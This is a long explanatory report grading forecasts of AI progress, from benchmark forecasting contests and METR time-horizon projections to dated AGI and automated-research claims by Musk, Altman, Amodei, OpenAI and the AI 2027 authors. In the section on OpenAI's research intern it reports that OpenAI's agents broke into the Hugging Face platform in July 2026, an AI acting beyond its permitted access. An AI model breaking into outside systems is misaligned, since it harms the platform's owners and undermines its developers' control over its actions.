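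None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself improves. Research also needs computing power, which faster programming doesn't provide, and the AI Futures Project says doubling coding speed would therefore speed up AI research overall much less. According to one formula that Kwa cites, a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output speeds up research 1.8-fold. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was still "well short" of doubling its overall rate of progress.

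## Benchmark forecasts: where experts expected too little

Dario Amodei gave no probability with his prediction about code, so anyone scoring it has to guess how confident he was. Forecasting contests avoid this problem by fixing the question and the deadline, collecting a probability or a range from each participant, and checking the answers later. Many of their questions about AI concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, unlike the companies that promised self-driving cars, which expected too much.

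Most of these forecasters were academics, policy researchers, professional forecasters or people who follow AI closely, and few were insiders. Their forecasts still help us judge insiders' predictions, because they show what well-informed people outside the AI companies expected from the same technology.

### Steinhardt's contest on the MATH benchmark

Jacob Steinhardt is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, so he is not an insider. His research group created MATH, a set of math contest problems, and in August 2021 the best AI system solved 6.9% of them. That month the group opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters had to predict the best scores at the end of June in each of the next four years on MATH and three other benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of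 multiple-choice exams that range from high-school to postgraduate level.

In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. The forecasters had expected a top score of 12.7% on MATH, but the best system reached 50.3%. On MMLU they had expected 57.1%, and the best system reached about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had considered likely. They also slightly underestimated progress on a video benchmark, but overestimated progress on classifying images altered to fool the system.

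The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the paper had come out a day later, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

The forecasters' longer-range forecasts were too low whatever the exact date. They expected about 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt thought ambitious, but the record was already 69.6% by June 2023. Progress they expected to take almost four years took less than two, a pace ratio above 2.

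Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look overconfident. But forecasters without that limit did no better. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026. He suspected that most machine learning researchers would have been even further off. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

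In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. This time the results were close to the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had listed ways systems might improve and estimated how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, although he forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked his own forecasts level with those of the public forecasting site Metaculus, ahead of those of AI experts in another contest, and further ahead of those of superforecasters. Because that contest had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, he compared its participants' forecasts with a newer Metaculus forecast instead of an actual result. He concluded that experts can forecast benchmarks well when they write down numbers and have an incentive to be accurate, but that their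 casual remarks are a poor guide. His own good result is based on only two questions, so it may be partly due to chance.

In a comment under the 2023 post, a participant in both contests wrote that he had withdrawn from the MMLU question because he had known the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 many months before the public did. An insider may already know most of the answer to a benchmark question whose deadline is a year away.

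### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute chose the experts for their knowledge and not for their employer, so they are not a sample of insiders. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion over four months, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

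By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
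| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad question is the easiest to score because its answer is yes or no. AI systems reached gold-medal level in the contest, which is for secondary-school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, so their Brier scores are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

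Those two scores look similar, although the experts thought gold almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did. The Brier score hardly distinguishes between low probabilities when the event happens. The difference is clearer in betting odds: a $1 bet on AI winning gold would have returned about $43 at the superforecasters' odds and about $12 at the experts' odds.

One surprise of this size is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, events given a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. But improvements in language models were behind all four, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

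Although the superforecasters did poorly on the AI questions, they were about as accurate as the experts across all 38 questions. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that continued the current trend and one that assumed nothing would change. The choice of questions somewhat favored the algorithms, because many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the algorithm that continued the trend.

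Participants expected too much of some other technologies. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. Both technologies need factories and heavy equipment, as robotaxis need cars and depots, while a laboratory can raise a benchmark score by training a new model.

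The institute also found no link between how accurately people had forecast 2024 and how worried they were about long-term dangers up to 2100. A good record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that someone's views about the long-term effects of AI are right.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents found the survey through the site's newsletter or X posts. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years of experience or less.

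Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most of them probably did not work at a leading AI company, so they do not count as insiders. But they are mostly junior people in AI who share the insiders' belief in short timelines, and they are the closest thing to a measured sample of the insiders' social circle.

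| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
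| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | About 0.1 |

The respondents forecast benchmark scores well. Their forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and only their Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 points. They had some help because OpenAI announced results for its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Measured from the o3 score, progress on SWE-Bench was only a little over half of what they forecast.

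Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The second group forecast the next year's scores on the research benchmarks slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

Respondents were much less accurate outside the benchmarks. Revenue was nearly double their forecast, and an outdated starting figure explains only part of the gap. The correct figure for the three companies' combined revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected the rate to double or triple within a year. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, but the rate grew about 4.8 times. Respondents also greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

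The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-Bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained the answer, so respondents were slightly underconfident. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained it.

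### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger and more expert survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in June 2025. The panel answers new questions every month. At launch it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They answer alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

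Only 20 of the industry members, about 6% of all the experts, worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel's median mostly reflects outsiders' forecasts. The institute found no systematic differences between the four expert groups in the first three rounds. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. As in the survey of economists and AI experts about jobs, industry staff's forecasts were not much like those of their chief executives.

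#### How far the panel is from the company leaders

The leaders of the main AI companies have mostly named dates before 2030 for AI that matches or exceeds people. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is decades later. In its spring 2026 round, the institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

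Quoting "2050" alone makes the experts sound more confident than they were. Their median answers gave an 80% chance of AGI at some point, with half of that chance falling before 2050, so the chance by 2050 was only about 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers as if one person had given them all. The definition of AGI is also stricter than most.

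The institute asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose a "rapid" progress scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The average answer was 23%, which became the panel's most quoted number. The institute first reported it as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but corrected its wording in November 2025 after readers objected. The experts had predicted a share of votes, without stating how sure they were of it or how likely they thought the scenario was.

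#### Where the panel has already been too cautious

In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more, and a quarter put it at 30% or less.

Little more than a year later, in October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed the same month.

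The experts were right that the event would probably happen, but much too cautious about when. If they had thought it equally likely in every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would imply only about a 7% chance by November 2026. The forecast's Brier score, a respectable 0.16, doesn't reflect how early the event came.

A forecast about programming was out of date even sooner. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems and the model solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

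The panel has noticed that it tends to expect AI progress later than it happens. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much.

Forecasters also distinguish between high scores and real ability. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling these forecasts optimistic. Many who gave an early date also argued that the test favours AI, because it includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, and because companies can enter system after system until one wins by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has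 a reason to play down AI's abilities, but it quotes the survey's written answers.

### Forecasting METR's time horizons

Ordinary benchmarks have a maximum score, and the best models often get close to it within a year or two. METR designed a measure without that limit. It pays skilled programmers to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. The model usually works several times faster than the human.

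METR fits a curve to each model's results. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *k* shows how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)^*k* must equal 0.25. If *k* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of only two hours. Forecasts that use different success rates therefore cannot go on the same scale.

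The horizon is also an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimated early on that horizons doubled every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*: a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, reported the same tenfold pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

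| Forecaster and date | Success rate | Forecast for end of 2026 | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts, April–May 2026 | 80% | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Panel's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 80% | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Panel's public members, April–May 2026 | 80% | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | 50% | 24 hours | 27 hours in November |

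The panel's forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey closed. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and on 8 May METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At the current pace, a model would have passed the experts' 3.4 hours about two weeks later. If the 80% horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months, it was about 12 hours by early December. This is a projection, but METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

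The panel also forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. On the same projection, a model reached that level around October 2026.

Cotra did much better. She studies AI forecasting, came third in the AI Digest survey, and now works at METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she extended the long-run trend to just under 20 hours, then raised her estimate to 24 because progress might have sped up. She thought there was a 60% chance of a result between about 15 and 40 hours. In March she decided that her forecast had been far too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By November the best public figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast.

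In an informal poll on the same question, about a dozen METR staff gave, on average, a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of the year and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. If the figure stays at 27 hours, those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.08. METR neither builds nor sells AI, so its staff are outsiders, but they test new models and sometimes see them before release. Their forecasts suggest that knowing the measurements well helps people predict them, even if they don't work at an AI company.

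Even a forecast based on a good trend can be too low. Using data up to April 2026, researchers projected how hard a task models could do without writing out any reasoning. Their median forecast was a time horizon of seven minutes by 2028, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes in autumn 2026.

#### How reliable the measure is

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Cotra's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 also had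 a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Very long tasks cause much of the difficulty in measuring the newest models, because there are few such tasks and the times people take on them are often estimates. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, but the newest models could already do most of them, and by May it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks to deal with this, so their figure of 27 hours is not quite comparable with the figures Cotra based the forecast on.

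The same multiple of task length also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons was easier to achieve than it looked, while recent growth has been on the harder part of the scale.

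### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine learning conferences since 2016. Some work at AI companies, but the respondents come from universities and laboratories around the world, so the surveys mainly measure the views of researchers outside Silicon Valley.

Several milestones came well before these researchers expected them. In 2016 their median forecast was that AI would write good high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022, for a pace ratio of about 1.5. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of building a payment website from scratch by 2028, and the same chance of downloading a language model and training it further without help. Coding agents could do both by 2026. It is too early to judge the 2016 forecasts for physical work, including retail work by 2031 and surgery by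 2053.

The researchers changed their forecasts quickly after ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The new dates may be more accurate, but the exact years deserve little weight because one year's news can change them so much.

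### Are models impressive early and useful late?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. His claim fits much of this record, and Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest results largely support it, with revenue as a possible exception.

The first half of the saying holds up well. People with short timelines forecast the 2025 benchmarks accurately, and the wider panel's forecasts about mathematics, programming and time horizons were too low. But the two camps were closer than the saying suggests. AI Digest respondents with longer timelines predicted the scores just as well, though they doubted how much the scores meant.

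Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that AI's horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on real work by their own staff. It puts the best 80% horizon on benchmarks at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on real work.

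The true gap is probably smaller. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from models' scores on other tests; METR did not measure it. When he compares the same models on both measures, the benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as described. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which sharply shortens its horizon. Still, only a very large correction would remove a gap of more than thirty times, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

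Benchmarks favour AI because they use tasks that a computer can mark, and developers can train models by trial and error on tasks of the same kind. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises METR's first tests of work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

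Revenue is the strongest evidence against the saying. Customers paid AI companies almost twice as much in 2025 as even a group with very short timelines had forecast, and businesses do not usually increase their spending that fast on something useless. The two findings are compatible because people can check what the AI produces. A robotaxi that fails one trip in five is useless, but a tool that fails one time in five can still help a programmer who can quickly spot and discard the bad answers. Revenue can therefore grow quickly long before AI can do a whole job unattended, which is what predictions of mass unemployment depend on.

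Models are also improving at work that needs judgement, though nobody has yet measured how fast. METR rated models' attempts at designing tests "clearly below the bar" in late 2025. A year later it rated attempts by newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar".

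## General AI and automated research: the dated claims

A benchmark forecast is easy to check because the test defines success, but claims about AGI often don't define the term, and some of the people who make them name a new date when the old one passes. OpenAI has been more specific, setting dated targets for automating its own research. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, also published long forecasts that are detailed enough for others to grade.

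This table lists the best-known claims that have expired or already come true.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020 | AI is vastly smarter than humans | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI is smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | Missed |
| Musk, May 2024 | AGI | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, before 2025 | AI can do what a PhD student can | End of 2025 | Missed |
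| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Missed, except arguably in software |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI systems produce novel insights | End of 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An AI research intern | September 2026 | Met |

### Musk's dates for AGI

Elon Musk runs Tesla and the AI company xAI. AGIRecord, a website that collects AGI predictions, quotes a 2020 New York Times interview in which he said AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years.

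Musk was more precise in April 2024, when he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). BusinessLIVE (2024) reported a looser date from the same interview. Musk defined AGI as "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it "probably next year, within two years", so the fair deadline is April 2026. A month after the interview, a Google product manager asked him how long AGI would take, and he replied "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

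As those dates approached, Musk named others. In late 2025 he told xAI's staff that the company might reach AGI in 2026. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and "no later than next year", as quoted by NDTV (2026). On 31 August he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In September, Jin's *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026) reported that Musk expected AI to surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. When asked that month how close xAI's Grok 4.8 model was to AGI, he answered that Grok 5 would be AGI, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

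The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, compares the April 2024 and August 2026 statements in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) and argues that Musk simply moved the date from 2025 to 2027. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars each time and got no reply. Musk's target moved back by 24 months in the 29 months between the statements, so it hardly got any closer. But the newer claim is slightly different. It is harder to meet because it requires AI to be superhuman at every task, but it covers only work done on a computer.

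Musk has also pushed back a more distant target. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would exceed all humans combined within five years, by 2029. At Davos he said 2030 or 2031. In July 2026 he again said AI would surpass human intelligence within five years (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*).

Someone who predicts "next year" every year will eventually be right, so each prediction should be scored separately. Musk's three misses would still count as misses if AGI arrived in 2027, but he would have been closer than most experts. If AGI arrived in 2028, his April 2024 forecast would have been about two years too early, while the 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would have been 22 years too late.

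### What Altman and Amodei expected of 2025

Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that in 2025 the first AI agents might "'join the workforce' and materially change the output of companies". An agent carries out tasks that take many steps, instead of only answering questions. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of such tasks.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent that July. The Information reports that the company wanted a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it. Usage peaked around the launch at four million paying users, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users but only 0.6% of its 680 million weekly users. Within a few months the number fell below one million, and OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion. A person with knowledge of the project said people didn't quite know what to do with an agent that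 could use a browser.

The agent also worked poorly. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes it spending fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. He concludes that nobody yet knew how to build the promised digital employees. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry had made "overpredictions" and that this would be the decade of the agent rather than the year of the agent.

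Programming was the exception. By September 2025 the annualized revenue of Anthropic's Claude Code was more than $500 million, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Altman had written only that "we may see the first" such agents, so a generous scorer could give him credit for this. But he was writing about companies in general, and agents did not noticeably increase most companies' output in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and are much closer to what Weil had described.

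Amodei predicted that AI would match a PhD student's abilities in 2025, according to City AM. AI could already answer many questions at that level. But a PhD student also chooses a problem and works on it for years, and OpenAI didn't announce even an automated research intern until September 2026.

OpenAI raised expectations for GPT-5 without making a prediction that anyone can score. In February 2025 Altman told an audience in Berlin, "I don't think I'm going to be smarter than GPT-5" (Emberton, *GPT-5 is here, and nobody is happy*). At the launch in August, he compared using the model to "talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Fortune, 2025). He also called it a "significant step along our path to AGI" (Pique Newsmagazine).

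Users soon posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography, and many wanted the older models back. Altman acknowledged early faults and restored access to the older models. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) points out that GPT-5 was several models, some quick to answer and others that reasoned for longer, so two people could have very different experiences. Emberton considers GPT-5 a solid improvement that suffered from Altman's teasing. A year later, Marcus wrote that Altman had said GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. This overstates Altman's claim, which was that GPT-5 talked like an expert. That claim was about knowledge rather than the ability to do tasks, and GPT-5's 50% time horizon was only about two and a quarter hours.

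### Novel insights in 2026

Altman's next dated forecast, from June 2025, did much better. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". At OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at the company, said its models had helped solve more than 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). The Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs followed that autumn, and results like these easily qualify as novel insights.

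In the same essay, Altman wrote that 2027 might bring "robots that can do tasks in the real world". That claim can't be scored, because factory robots have done such tasks for decades and he didn't say which new tasks he meant.

Altman's statements about superintelligence are harder to reconcile. In the June 2025 essay, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. But in an interview reported in September 2026, which Marcus quotes, Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a short-term path to it. He may have become more doubtful in the summer of 2025, after GPT-5's reception, or he may have expressed more confidence in the essay than he had.

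### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set two targets for automating the company's research. The Information reported that OpenAI expected systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. Altman said he would rather define "a true automated AI researcher" than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

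OpenAI met the first target on 6 September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" while people direct it, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for several days. It gives these figures for mid-August:

| Measure | OpenAI's research organisation |
|---|---|
| Daily agent use by the median researcher, at prices outside customers pay | More than $600 |
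| Daily agent use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 |
| Agent running time for each day of human work | 3.1 eight-hour days |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since records began in January 2025 |
| Successful 4–8 hour tasks that needed at least one human intervention, over the previous six months | More than half |

Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. The 3.1 figure measures how long OpenAI's agents ran, though *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as more than three days of research output. An agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) similarly says the figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Agents also account for only part of the increase in experiments, since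 OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. This is a fair warning about how companies choose their targets, but OpenAI's definition fits the ordinary meaning of "intern", since human interns also work on well-defined tasks under supervision and often need help. Patwardhan said that OpenAI's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help, which is better evidence than spending or running time.

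The next target is much harder. As Kahn describes it, the system due by March 2028 would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. In August 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal part of the output of OpenAI's agents, and people chose the priorities and judged the results. The outcome of the first target is therefore weak evidence about whether the company will meet the second.

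OpenAI could also miss the date by choice. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Pachocki wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Restrictions so far have mostly redirected the work. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power used for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. A longer pause could make OpenAI miss the date even if it knew how to build the automated researcher, so a miss would not necessarily mean that it had misjudged the technology.

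### Amodei's "powerful AI" and the other open dates

Amodei avoids the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. They would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any software a person can, and work alone for hours, days or even weeks. By December 2026, with a few months of the predicted period left, AI had reached that level in mathematics but not in most disciplines, and public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours.

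In an August 2023 podcast, Amodei said that in two to three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. Chatbots could do that before August 2026, so the forecast came true. Some critics cite the podcast to accuse him of always placing AGI two to three years away, but the threshold he described then was far lower. In January 2025 he gave the same period for "powerful AI", so that forecast runs until January 2028.

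| Who and when | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Early 2027 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI can do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI is smarter than any human | End of 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Powerful AI | January 2028 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Musk, September 2026 | AI surpasses people in every field | End of 2028 |
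| Altman, January 2025 | AGI, "probably" | January 2029 |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI has all human cognitive abilities, "probably" | 2030 |

Altman's date comes from a Bloomberg interview, quoted by VentureBeat (2025), in which he said he expected AGI during the current presidential term. The deadlines for seven of the eight claims will pass by January 2029, so within about two years there will be far more evidence about insiders' AGI forecasts.

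### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates coding early in 2027, uses that to speed up its research, and builds superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario includes numbers for 2025 and 2026 so that people could check whether events were following it.

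In early 2026 they graded the first year by calculating what amounts to a pace ratio for each number. The results varied widely:

- The best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025. The scenario had 85%, so the actual rise was less than a fifth of the predicted one.
- OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had a leading company worth that much in June.
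- Computing power grew roughly as predicted, except perhaps for the largest single training run.
- AI sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025.

The AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65%. It averaged the predictions within each category first, so that the seven about computing power, out of fifteen in total, would not dominate the result. Weighting all fifteen predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

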